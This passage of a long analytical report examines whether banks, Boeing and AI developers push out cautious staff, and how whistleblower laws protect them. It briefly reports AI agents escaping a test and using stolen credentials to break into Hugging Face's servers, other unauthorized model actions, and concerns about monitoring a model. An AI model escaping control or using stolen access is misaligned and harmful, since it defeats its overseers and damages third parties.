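One bank can't show whether the standing of risk managers makes a difference in general. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, a study published in its journal version in 2013, compared 72 American bank holding companies, which together held 78% of the assets of the country's banking system in 2007. They scored each company every year on six questions:

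- Did it have a chief risk officer responsible for the whole company?
- Was that person an executive officer?
- Was he or she among the five best-paid executives?
- How large was the risk officer's pay, leaving out shares and options, relative to the chief executive's total pay?
- Did any independent director on the board's risk committee have experience in finance?
- Did the committee meet more often than the average across all the companies?

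The researchers combined the answers into a single index using a statistical method that gives the most weight to measures that tend to rise and fall together. Companies had to publish pay only for their five best-paid executives, so if the risk officer wasn't among them, the researchers assumed he or she earned slightly less than the fifth.

Companies with a higher index in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans, higher profits and higher shareholder returns in the crisis years of 2007 and 2008. Their share prices also fell less on their worst days. Each additional standard deviation on the index went with an average loss about 11% smaller on the worst 5% of trading days. Over the whole period from 1995 to 2010, the average company's shares lost 4.7% on such days. An index one standard deviation higher went with a loss of between 4.1% and 4.4%, depending on the statistical model, which is a useful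 reduction but too small to make a reckless bank safe.

Strong risk managers may have restrained traders and executives, or banks that wanted less risk may have both taken less of it and given their risk managers more power. Some of the models compared each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of lasting differences between banks, such as a conservative culture, but not the effect of changes in a bank's appetite for risk. Ellul and Yerramilli ran further tests, which suggested that such changes could not explain the whole result, but they acknowledge that the two explanations are very hard to separate.

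Another of their results suggests that the second explanation matters. Banks that suffered most in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management than others over the following decade, and did not strengthen it any faster. If banks mainly learned from their losses, the worst hit should have improved most. It seems more likely that some banks had a lasting preference for risk and so gave their risk managers little power.

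Banks in the study were also adding risk managers in the years before the crisis, which counts against a simple story in which they shed their cautious staff and then collapsed. In 1994 only 40% of these companies had a chief risk officer, and by 2008 all of them did. The share with a risk officer among the five best-paid executives rose from 11% in 1994 to 44% in 2009. Banks that gave their risk managers more standing did better. The index doesn't measure how cautious these people were or how many of their predecessors had left, so it can't show selection. It does suggest that an organization can lose the benefit of cautious staff by giving them too little power, even if they stay.

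### Boeing: fear among the people who certify aircraft

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), lets some Boeing employees approve parts of the company's designs on the FAA's behalf. These employees must be independent of Boeing's commercial interests, even though Boeing decides their pay and career prospects.

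A US House committee, which reported on the crashes in 2020, obtained an internal Boeing survey of these employees from 2016. Of those who replied, 39% perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it. In February 2024, an expert panel convened by the FAA found that Boeing had since reorganized the unit, which reduced the opportunities for retaliation but did not eliminate them, particularly in decisions about salaries and unpaid furloughs.

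Selection can act at those points. A manager who resents a delay could rank the engineer who caused it slightly lower each year, and that engineer would then be among the first laid off in a downturn. The panel found that this could happen, but it did not find that Boeing had lost cautious engineers as a result. The survey is evidence that staff were afraid, and so perhaps kept quiet, but not that cautious staff were selected against.

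### Why disasters are a biased sample

Investigators studied these organizations because they had serious failures. There is no public inquiry when a bank dismisses its head of risk and then prospers. Without such cases for comparison, it is impossible to tell whether losing cautious staff makes an organization more dangerous, or by how much.

Inquiries into disasters can't show whether companies that pushed out their cautious staff have more than their share of disasters, because no inquiry collects the percentage of all companies that did so. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 companies have pushed out their cautious staff. If this has no effect on safety and 1% of all companies suffer a disaster, there will be three disasters among the 300 and seven among the rest. An investigator who studies all ten will find a dismissed employee who had warned of danger in three of them, and each will make a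 convincing story. If pushing out cautious staff instead tripled the risk, there would be nine such cases among the 300 and still seven disasters among the rest. She could not tell whether three in ten or nine in 16 was unusually high without knowing that 30% of all companies had pushed out their cautious staff.

Warnings have the same problem, because large organizations get many of them and investigators search the files after a disaster for the one that came true. If engineers had objected to an earlier shuttle launch that went well, few people outside NASA would have heard of the objection. A manager who overruled 50 warnings may have been right about 49 of them, and hindsight makes the remaining one look much clearer than it did at the time. Vaughan reduced this problem by reading what NASA's engineers wrote before the Challenger launch. Much of the evidence on motives at HBOS comes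 from accounts people gave after the collapse, when they had reputations to defend.

The bias can also hide harm. A company that loses its cautious staff may get worse in ways too small to prompt an inquiry, such as more refunds, more rework or more claimants paid the wrong amount. It may also be lucky for years, as most of the fast employees in the earlier example were. Ellul and Yerramilli avoided part of the problem by scoring banks on how they looked before the crisis and including those that survived it. Researchers could study selection the same way by identifying every bank that replaced an experienced risk manager with a novice in, say, 2004, and comparing those banks with the rest, whether or not they later failed.

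## Are cautious staff being pushed out of companies that build AI?

Since 2024, several well-known safety researchers have resigned or been dismissed from companies that build AI. Hindsight distorts these cases less than Paul Moore's at HBOS, because the researchers made their concerns public before the outcome was known. But the cases are no more representative than his. They came to light because someone posted a resignation letter, sued or spoke to a reporter.

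The cautious staff in these disputes are mostly concern-raisers rather than cautious users, so usage targets have little bearing on them.

### How responsible people could make up an irresponsible company

*Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* (2025), an essay by Vojta Kovarik, argues that a company could take risks that almost everyone who works there would reject. Kovarik reasons that a company can't lose more than everything it has, so in purely financial terms the end of the world is no worse for it than bankruptcy. By this reasoning, a company that pursued only its financial interests would choose a 10% chance of destroying the world over the certain loss of a fifth of its market share.

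Employees would presumably object, but hiring can screen out many objectors. Suppose the true risk is 10%, and 1,000 qualified engineers estimate it as follows.

| Engineers | Their estimate of the risk |
|---|---|
| 200 | 1% |
| 300 | 5% |
| 300 | 11% |
| 200 | 25% |

The average estimate of the risk is 10%, which is correct. If the company hires only from the 500 who put the risk at 5% or less, the average among its staff will be about 3.4%, and they will believe the gamble is much safer than it is. If the true risk were 3%, though, the same filter would make the company's staff more accurate than the profession as a whole.

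A company can also isolate its worried staff. If three teams that seldom talk each know one of the three facts needed to recognize a danger, nobody will recognize it. A separate risk team might recognize the danger but have few friends elsewhere in the company. Kovarik points out that underfunding such a team might be enough to make its members leave, so the company wouldn't have to fire them.

Even employees who all oppose a decision may go along with it. Someone who refuses can expect the company to replace her with someone who complies, in which case she loses her job and changes nothing. Suppose ten engineers would all like to stop a launch, it takes four refusals to stop it, and each engineer values stopping it at 20 times what her job is worth to her. Her refusal makes the difference only if exactly three of the other nine also refuse:

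chance of making the difference = 84 × p³ × (1 − p)⁶

Here p is the chance that any one colleague refuses, and 84 is the number of ways to choose three people from nine. If she thinks p is 20%, her refusal has an 18% chance of making the difference. Refusing is then worth about 3.5 times her job, so she refuses. If she thinks p is 5%, the chance is below 1%, refusing is worth about 0.15 times her job, and she complies. If all ten think p is 5%, they all comply and the launch goes ahead, even though none of them wants it to.

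These mechanisms can operate without anyone planning them. Kovarik believes they affect real AI companies to some extent but doesn't claim to know how much, and accepts that the overall effect might even favour responsible behaviour.

### An OpenAI employee's reply

An OpenAI employee who posts as leogao offered some guesses in the essay's comments. leogao called selective hiring "very real", saying that many people who think AI could cause human extinction refuse to join OpenAI, and that those who join and care a great deal often become very stressed and leave. By leogao's account, most of the worried people who left felt sidelined or unhappy and chose to go, and only Leopold Aschenbrenner had arguably lost his job for acting on such beliefs. leogao thought the circumstances of his case were complicated and that other people had done as much and kept their jobs.

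leogao doubted that isolation was a major cause. Teams in any large company tend not to talk to one another, and getting them to talk often doesn't change what they do. Rewards seemed to matter more. OpenAI promotes people and gives them resources when their work is obviously useful to the company, so safety research does best if it also improves the product or prevents an embarrassing failure. A researcher who studies dangers ten years away is in much the same position as Ana, whose manager can't see the errors she prevents. leogao thought a company had little choice about this if it wanted to use its resources well.

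If this account is right, OpenAI selected against worried people mainly by not attracting them and by letting them become discouraged, as Schneider's theory would predict. Another commenter argued that a company whose behaviour drives such people away has in effect filtered them out. leogao thought it was normal for most people at a large company to treat their job as just a job.

Growth can shrink the share of worried staff even if nobody leaves. leogao wrote that OpenAI had roughly doubled in size every year. Suppose a company starts with 100 employees, 30 of them worried about catastrophic risks, and doubles three times. If 5% of its 700 recruits are worried, 65 of its 800 employees will be worried, or about 8%. This large selection effect comes entirely from hiring, so it would not show up in a count of dismissals and resignations.

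### OpenAI's departures and exit agreements in 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher at OpenAI, left in April 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that he resigned in protest after losing confidence in the company. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike left in May. They had led the "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI systems far more capable than people. Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", but Sutskever suggested that he was leaving for a project of personal interest and called OpenAI's progress "nothing short of miraculous".

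Kokotajlo said in an interview for *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that by August only about 16 of roughly 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI) remained at OpenAI. The company defines AGI as autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work. He thought people had been "individually giving up" as OpenAI turned toward products, and that those who focused on AGI safety were increasingly marginalized, though he couldn't speak for all of them. OpenAI said it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems" and that rigorous debate about risks was crucial. It had dissolved the superalignment team, but some of those who stayed did similar work on other teams.

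Losing 14 of 30 people within months is high turnover. At a rate of 15% a year, four or five would have left in a full year. But the count comes from a critic of the company, covers people in one kind of job, and leaves out anyone OpenAI hired to replace them. Departures also tend to cluster, because people have less reason to stay after a respected leader leaves. To show that OpenAI selects against cautious staff, one would need the same count for its other researchers.

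Some of these people kept working on AI safety elsewhere. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reports that Leike and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, moved to Anthropic. Their moves fit Hirschman's argument that the people who care most leave first when they have good alternatives. OpenAI could therefore lose cautious staff without the industry losing any. Whether that makes the industry safer depends on which company builds the most dangerous systems, because researchers who move to Anthropic can no longer object to decisions from inside OpenAI.

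OpenAI may also have lost little of value. Goldman reports that Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, three leading AI researchers, considered the fear of a catastrophe overblown. This is the merit objection again, but it is much harder to test than it was for Ana, because nobody can count the catastrophes that a safety researcher prevented. In Ana's case, an insurer can plant errors in a few reports and count how many she catches.

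OpenAI also dismissed two researchers that spring, Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Woo and Palazzolo, who reported the dismissals for The Information, couldn't establish what they were accused of leaking. Aschenbrenner worked on a safety team and was an ally of Sutskever, who had taken part in a failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive a few months earlier. Izmailov worked on reasoning but had also spent time on the safety team. The two researchers' views on safety, the alleged leak and the struggle over Altman could each explain the dismissals, which is presumably why leogao called Aschenbrenner's case complicated.

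The public record from before mid-2024 probably understates how many people left OpenAI over safety. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety, lists disputes over non-disparagement clauses, which barred departing employees from criticizing the company, and equity clawbacks, under which they could lose shares they had already earned. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. But the threat could still have kept people quiet, since an employee with most of her savings in OpenAI shares had good reason not to risk losing them.

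### Resignations and reorganizations in 2026

Several people left AI developers within days of one another in February 2026. They gave quite different reasons, although the timing suggested a common cause. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* describes most of these departures.

| Who left | Company | What they or the company said |
|---|---|---|
| Mrinank Sharma, head of safeguards research | Anthropic | Felt constant pressure to set aside what matters most; planned to study poetry |
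| Zoë Hitzig, research scientist | OpenAI | Objected to advertising in ChatGPT |
| Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, co-founders | xAI | Posted friendly farewells; Elon Musk implied that he had pushed them out |

Sharma and Hitzig both raised concerns. Sharma wrote in his letter that "the world is in peril", according to 10News, though he was writing about more than AI. Wu and Ba didn't say they left over safety, so it would be a mistake to count all four as departures of cautious staff.

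The same week, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive, in early January. OpenAI accused her of sexual discrimination, which she denies. Tech Brew notes that she had opposed a planned adult mode for ChatGPT and questioned the company's safeguards against child exploitation. An employer might well invent an unrelated offence to retaliate, but people who raise concerns can also commit real offences, so the order of events doesn't show which happened here.

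OpenAI also reduced the independence of its safety teams without necessarily reducing the number of people in them. In February it dissolved a seven-person team responsible for keeping its work true to its mission, and gave the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, the title "chief futurist". Later in the year its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left as the company merged safety into its research division. According to The Next Web, chief research officer Mark Chen reasoned that safety staff who work inside research can influence a model from the start, whereas a separate team checks it just before launch. Critics replied that a team reporting to the head of research has less power to delay a product.

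The company then split up the group that assessed catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and moved the work into the teams that build the systems. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* also gives the argument for the change, which is that a central risk team can become a place where warnings are "filed rather than acted on", and its members may know the models less well than the engineers do. NASA's experience before the Columbia accident supports the critics, because its safety staff lacked independence. But Chen could point to HBOS, where the central risk function had little influence over the divisions that made the loans.

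Reorganizations had made AI ethics work harder even before the current disputes. Sanna Ali and colleagues (2023) interviewed technology workers responsible for bringing AI ethics into product development. These workers struggled to get attention for ethics when a product launch was approaching, and their companies set goals using metrics that didn't fit ethics. Frequent team changes cut them off from the people and knowledge they needed. Raising an issue was therefore a considerable personal risk, especially for people from marginalized groups.

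David Widder and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21 about their ethical concerns, which ranged from bugs to the existence of their industry. Even engineers with a fair amount of power often couldn't resolve these concerns, partly because they feared for their jobs or immigration status and partly because of what their employers rewarded. Both studies explain why people who raise concerns might give up, but neither followed people's careers, so they don't show that those people left more often than their colleagues.

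### Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI

In June 2026, engineer Devin Kim sued xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, for retaliation and wrongful discharge. *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, gives his account. Kim joined xAI in 2024 and was promoted to an important leadership post within months. He says he repeatedly complained that the company was neglecting safety, particularly in its chatbot Grok, and that this made unlawful acts virtually certain. According to the lawsuit, Jimmy Ba fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present on AI safety to the company's leaders.

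xAI and SpaceX had not responded when Reuters reported the suit, so only Kim's side is public. His early promotion shows that xAI was willing to advance him at first, but not whether managers already knew his views.

In his lawsuit, Kim says that Musk expected proper safety testing and that Ba, Kim's supervisor, ignored Musk's instructions. If so, a single manager, rather than the company as a whole, removed an employee who had raised concerns, and did so against Musk's stated wishes. Ba left five months later. A count of departures over that period would include both men, but we couldn't tell from it whether the company selected against cautious staff without a record of each man's views on safety.

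Kim became president of the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the test of freelance work described earlier. Like many of the fraud whistleblowers Dey and colleagues studied, he found another good job, but he no longer works where Grok's developers make decisions.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's most disputed dismissals followed a security incident. In July 2026 the company revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI asked METR to investigate independently, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On 1 October, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, two of whom had worked on the company's own investigation.

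*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) and *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) report what each of the three researchers said.

| Employee | Work at OpenAI | Their account of the dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Hugging Face investigation; technical contact for METR | OpenAI told him, verbally, that it objected to how he had communicated with METR |
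| Jasmine Wang | Program manager on the safety team | OpenAI said she had accessed an executive's email; she says it gave her access for recruiting and never acted on her request to remove it |
| Mikita Balesni | Hugging Face investigation; commitments to keep AI systems possible to monitor | He believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its corporate interests |

On 8 October the dismissed staff published a joint letter. They denied leaking the concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model that The Information reported on 1 September, and denied any misconduct in their dealings with METR. They feared that the company might use their dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access. They wrote that the dismissals had left colleagues "afraid to speak".

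OpenAI replied the next day. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes its statement that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and said the dismissals were "not about safety concerns or speaking out". It has not published the details. Nolan's *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (2026) points out that AI developers alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

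Both accounts could be partly true. Employees who work with outside auditors have to exchange sensitive information with outsiders, so they have far more opportunities than other staff to break a rule about it. Suppose a company has 100 such employees and 1,900 others, and fires everyone who breaks the rule. If 5% of the first group and 0.5% of the second break it each year, the company would dismiss five of the 100 and nine or ten of the 1,900. Even without any retaliation, the staff who cooperate with auditors would lose their jobs at ten times the rate of everyone else.

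OpenAI's records of comparable breaches by staff outside safety, if released, would show whether it treated these three more harshly. If product engineers had received warnings for the same thing, that would be strong evidence against OpenAI. If it had fired them too, the question would be whether the rule needs an exception for people whose job is to talk to auditors.

The dismissals may have affected the remaining staff more than they changed the make-up of the workforce. The company lost three employees, but everyone else saw or read that a guard had walked Korbak out of the building. AIWI, an organization that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, says OpenAI had already built a tool that searches internal messages and email to identify which employees had access to leaked information. AIWI relied on published reports and did not ask OpenAI about them. If staff conclude from this that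 speaking to outsiders is dangerous, more of them could stay silent even if no one else leaves.

At the end of October, 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to Altman asking him to protect whistleblowers and to keep a pause on OpenAI's models until independent oversight exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). The letter puts pressure on OpenAI but gives no new evidence about why it dismissed the three.

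### The worried people who stay

There is also good evidence that AI developers still employ many people who worry about catastrophe. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. The signatories included senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) describes the letter and a dispute that followed in September.

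The signatories far outnumber the people who have publicly resigned over safety. They would make up 13% of a combined workforce of 10,000 but only about 4% of a workforce of 30,000, so the letter doesn't show what share of staff are worried. The letter may still make it easier for worried staff to act. An engineer who assumes that each colleague has a 5% chance of refusing a dangerous launch may raise that estimate after seeing colleagues' names on a letter. In the example of ten engineers, raising it to 20% was enough to change her decision.

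Jacob Coxon, who had researched how to train AI models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September and publicly warned that neither company was acting responsibly. Two colleagues who were still working at Anthropic agreed with parts of his statement. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

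Hubinger and Marks both hold leading posts, so at Anthropic such views evidently don't prevent promotion, at least within safety research. If Marks is right about senior staff in general, his remark is the most direct evidence against the hypothesis at AI developers. It is still one person's observation, and several processes could produce the same pattern:

- Companies may promote worried people more often.
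- Senior staff may learn things that make them more worried.
- Senior staff may feel freer to say what juniors also think.
- People who joined when the companies were small may have been more worried than later recruits, and may since have risen.

The last of these explanations is compatible with strong selection against worried applicants. In the company that doubled three times, 30% of the original 100 employees were worried, compared with 5% of the recruits. If the original employees now hold the senior posts, concern rises steeply with seniority even though hiring has cut the worried share of the whole company from 30% to 8%. The pattern would disappear as the original employees left. Comparing people of different ranks who joined in the same year would help separate these explanations.

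Coxon's account also suggests that employing worried people may not be enough to make a company cautious. He thought OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped the stakes. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but believed they had to build the most powerful systems first because no competitor would be as responsible. A commenter on Kovarik's essay found it worrying that people at so many AI companies believe their own company would use its power better than whoever replaced it, since most of them must be wrong. A developer could therefore hire, keep and promote cautious people and still take the risks they fear, so the share of worried staff is a poor guide to how a company behaves.

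Some decisions suggest that warnings have an effect. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated unauthorized actions by their models, although OpenAI also began training a much more powerful model on 28 August. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in tests of alignment, meaning how well an AI system does what its developers intend. Someone had to run those tests, report the bad result and persuade executives to accept the delay.

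Three days after that report, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni. A company can evidently act on a formal test result and dismiss safety staff at about the same time. Perhaps it welcomes concerns raised through its own procedures but is much less tolerant of information going to outsiders. If so, among staff who raise concerns, it would lose only those who go around its procedures.

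### Why the public record can't settle the question

People who resign over safety often explain why in public, while people who stay rarely announce it. Suppose an AI company employs 2,000 people, 400 of whom are worried about catastrophic risks. Each year 10% of both groups leave, so 40 worried people and 160 others go. If a quarter of the worried leavers publish a warning and no other leavers explain why they left, the public hears about ten departures a year, all over safety. Yet if 40 of the 200 replacements are worried, the company still has 400 worried employees.

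It is just as easy to make the opposite error and overlook departures that get no publicity. If twice as many of the worried staff leave but say nothing, because they hold shares or want a reference, the company could lose 80 of its 400 in a year without any news coverage. Applicants who decide against joining are even harder to see. If leogao is right that many worried people refuse to join OpenAI, the largest part of the selection may leave no public record.

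Collections of cases share these problems. AIWI identified more than 70 whistleblowing cases and by March 2026 had published 22, six of them with names. It found that outcomes varied and were "not universally negative". Shane Jones, who warned publicly in 2024 about violent output from Microsoft's image generator, still worked at Microsoft. OpenAI accounted for six of the 16 anonymous cases and xAI for five, but we can't tell whether these numbers are high without knowing how many people at each company had raised concerns. A company may also produce more cases because its staff are more willing to talk to reporters.

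A company can also appear to treat its staff well because no one has complained publicly. The Future of Life Institute found no public record of retaliation or disputes over secrecy agreements at the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai. Their staff may have had no complaints, or they may have had complaints but no safe way to make them public.

To measure selection, a developer would need to know how cautious its applicants, recruits and existing staff are, and then compare the ratings, promotions and departures of more and less cautious staff. An outside body would have to collect the answers in confidence, since people who fear retaliation won't tell their employer that they are worried. It would also have to repeat the survey each year, to distinguish selection from staff changing their views.

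An easier first step would be to study the 1,300 people who signed the July letter. A researcher with access to personnel files could match each signatory with a colleague who didn't sign but had the same employer, job, rank and year of joining, then compare how many in each group were still there a year later. If about 15% of staff normally leave in a year, this comparison could detect a difference in departure rates of roughly four percentage points.

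Promotion would be harder to study. If 18% of signatories and 20% of the others were promoted (the w of 0.9 used earlier), the researcher would need about 6,000 people in each group to be reasonably sure of detecting the gap in a single year. Pooling several years would help. Signatories may also be the people who felt most secure in their jobs, in which case the comparison would miss what happens to worried colleagues who were afraid to sign.

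## What protects cautious staff, and does it work?

Whistleblower law protects people who report something, so it can help employees whose employer retaliates against them for raising a concern. It does little for cautious users who have only worked more slowly or used AI less. Their protection depends mainly on how their employers rate and promote staff.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, an AI model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In January, *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known examples. More companies have probably crossed the threshold since, because developers keep training larger models.

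Any employee of such a company has protection when reporting a breach of the law, including SB 53 itself. For example, SB 53 forbids the largest developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risks, so an employee who sees one can report it to the state's Attorney General. Only a "covered employee" has protection when reporting a danger that breaks no law. This means someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone. According to LawAI, courts could read this to include anyone who works on information security, or only a few members of the safety team. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. Contractors don't qualify, although developers often hire them to test models.

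The danger must also be a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It must arise from a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. LawAI points out that a cyberattack does not count if a person directs the model to carry it out, however large the attack.

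SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports to a manager, a covered colleague with authority to investigate, a federal authority or the Attorney General, but not one who goes to the press. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also provide an anonymous internal channel. They must update the person who made the report every month, and share reports and responses every quarter with officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses.

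An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Under the statute, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), she must first show that her report was probably a contributing factor in the retaliation, though not necessarily the only one. The developer then loses unless it proves by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons even without her report. A court can halt the retaliation while the case continues, and it must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues when deciding whether to do so. If she wins, the court can order the developer to pay her legal fees.

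The state can also impose a fine of up to $10,000, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of SB 53. For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, $10,000 is 0.002% of that revenue, so the risk of a lawsuit probably deters developers more than the fine does.

SB 53 also does not ensure that anyone will act on a warning, so a researcher could keep her job and still see the company release the model unchanged. LawAI notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger breaks no law.

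### European law

The European Union's 2019 whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It covers more people than SB 53, including contractors, job applicants and former staff. As LawAI notes, it also covers a whistleblower's family, which matters where couples work in the same industry. The AI Act regulates some uses of AI as well as its development, so the directive can also help staff at organizations that adopt AI.

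A protected report must concern a breach of the law. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a researcher whose employer ignores a serious danger may well have a breach to report. She can report inside the company or go straight to the authorities. She can go public if they fail to act in time, or if she has good reason to think the public is in imminent danger. If her employer then punishes her, it must prove it had other grounds. Courts can order interim relief and compensation, but each country sets its own penalties, so the strength of the remedy depends partly on where she works.

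### The proposed US act

The United States has no federal whistleblower law for AI staff, though it has such laws for aviation, food safety, nuclear power and mining (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, 2025). In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced a bill to create one, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025).

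The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a breach of federal law connected with AI, or an employer's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). They could report to a manager, a regulator, the Attorney General or Congress. The bill also covers reports of security weaknesses that would let outsiders steal a model, but not disclosures to the media (Bullock and Arnold, 2025, *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*). An employee who won her case could get her job back, with double back pay and compensation, and no contract could waive these rights.

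Gitau and colleagues support the bill but object to its wording about responding appropriately, because an employer could point to any response, however superficial, and argue that the employee had no protection. The bill also leaves out many researchers at outside organizations that test models, because they work for neither the developer nor its contractors in the usual sense. It contains no fines, and Gitau and colleagues propose a maximum of 1% of worldwide revenue per violation, or up to $100 million for a company with $10 billion in revenue.

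The bill had not passed by August 2026, when Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, urged Congress to strengthen it. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defense bill. But a Senate vote to take up the defense bill failed, 50 to 46, according to POGO (2026), a group that monitors the US government. POGO reported in September that the Senate might negotiate with the House using only its committee's version of the defense bill, in which case senators might never vote on the amendment.

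Congress could also remove California's protections. Stan reported in September that a Senate draft would override state AI laws (*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). A House draft published in June has its own section on retaliation against AI whistleblowers (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026).

### Who would have a claim?

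Suppose Priya, a safety researcher at a large AI developer in San Francisco, tells the Attorney General that a new model gives expert-level help with making a biological weapon. Tom, an engineer at the same company, tells his manager that its chatbot sometimes recommends dangerous doses of a common medicine. He thinks a few people could be badly hurt but knows of no law the company has broken. Nora, at the insurer, gets a poor rating for using AI too little. All three then lose their jobs.

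| Law | Priya, who reports a catastrophic risk | Tom, who reports a lesser harm | Nora, who reports nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California law, including SB 53 | Yes | Only if he reasonably believes the company is breaking a law | No |
| EU directive, if they worked in the EU | Yes, if the danger involves a breach of the AI Act | Only if the harm involves a breach of the AI Act or another law the directive covers | No |
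| Proposed US act | Yes, if the company failed to respond appropriately | Possibly, if the danger is substantial and specific and the company failed to respond appropriately | No |

Tom would be better off in New York, where LawAI says existing law can protect someone who reports a risk of significant harm to even one person. In California he would first need to find a law that the chatbot's advice might break, which an engineer may not know how to do.

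Nora has no whistleblower claim because her manager acted on a usage log, not on a warning from her. She might have had one if she had told him that the AI system was underpaying claimants in breach of insurance law. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's guide for employers, notes that ordinary state retaliation laws can apply when a company dismisses someone who has complained about weak AI safeguards. But the insurer could argue that it would have dismissed her anyway for low usage. If its usage rule disadvantaged women or older staff, she might have a discrimination claim, but that claim would not depend on her caution.

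Even Priya would struggle to prove that she was denied a promotion because of her report. Suppose her company promotes 20% of staff but only 18% of equally able people who have raised concerns. Of 100 people who have raised concerns, 82 miss out, and 80 of them would have missed out anyway. Nobody can tell which two were passed over for raising concerns, so none of the 82 could easily win a case. Whistleblower law is therefore much better suited to an abrupt dismissal than to a small disadvantage that compounds over several promotions.

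### What company channels show about trust

OpenAI (2026) published a revised Raising Concerns Policy in January that forbids retaliation. Staff can raise concerns with managers, human resources, compliance or legal staff, or anonymously through a 24-hour "Integrity Line". Some reports may reach the board's audit committee. Staff may also report to government agencies, including California's Attorney General, but OpenAI otherwise forbids them to reveal trade secrets.

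A company can offer an anonymous reporting channel and still pressure people to keep quiet. OpenAI opened its Integrity Line in April 2024, while its exit agreements still discouraged departing staff from criticizing the company.

In July 2025, AIWI and more than 30 other organizations and scholars asked AI developers to publish their whistleblowing policies. OpenAI was then the only one of the six companies AIWI examined that had done so. They also asked for figures on reports, outcomes and complaints of retaliation, and on whether staff knew about the reporting channels and trusted them. The Information reports that one unnamed company responded with a cease-and-desist letter, and that Anthropic updated its approach before OpenAI did.

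According to The Information, OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers have also lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose trade secrets. Wilson and colleagues reply that an employee can often report the result of a safety test without explaining how the model works. Federal trade-secret law already protects some confidential disclosures to officials and lawyers.

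There is little public evidence on whether staff trust the channels. Wilson and colleagues quote an anonymous survey in which one AI employee expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Another had not known of any government channel and believed using one would have breached a confidentiality agreement. These comments come from 2025 or earlier and don't show how common such views are.

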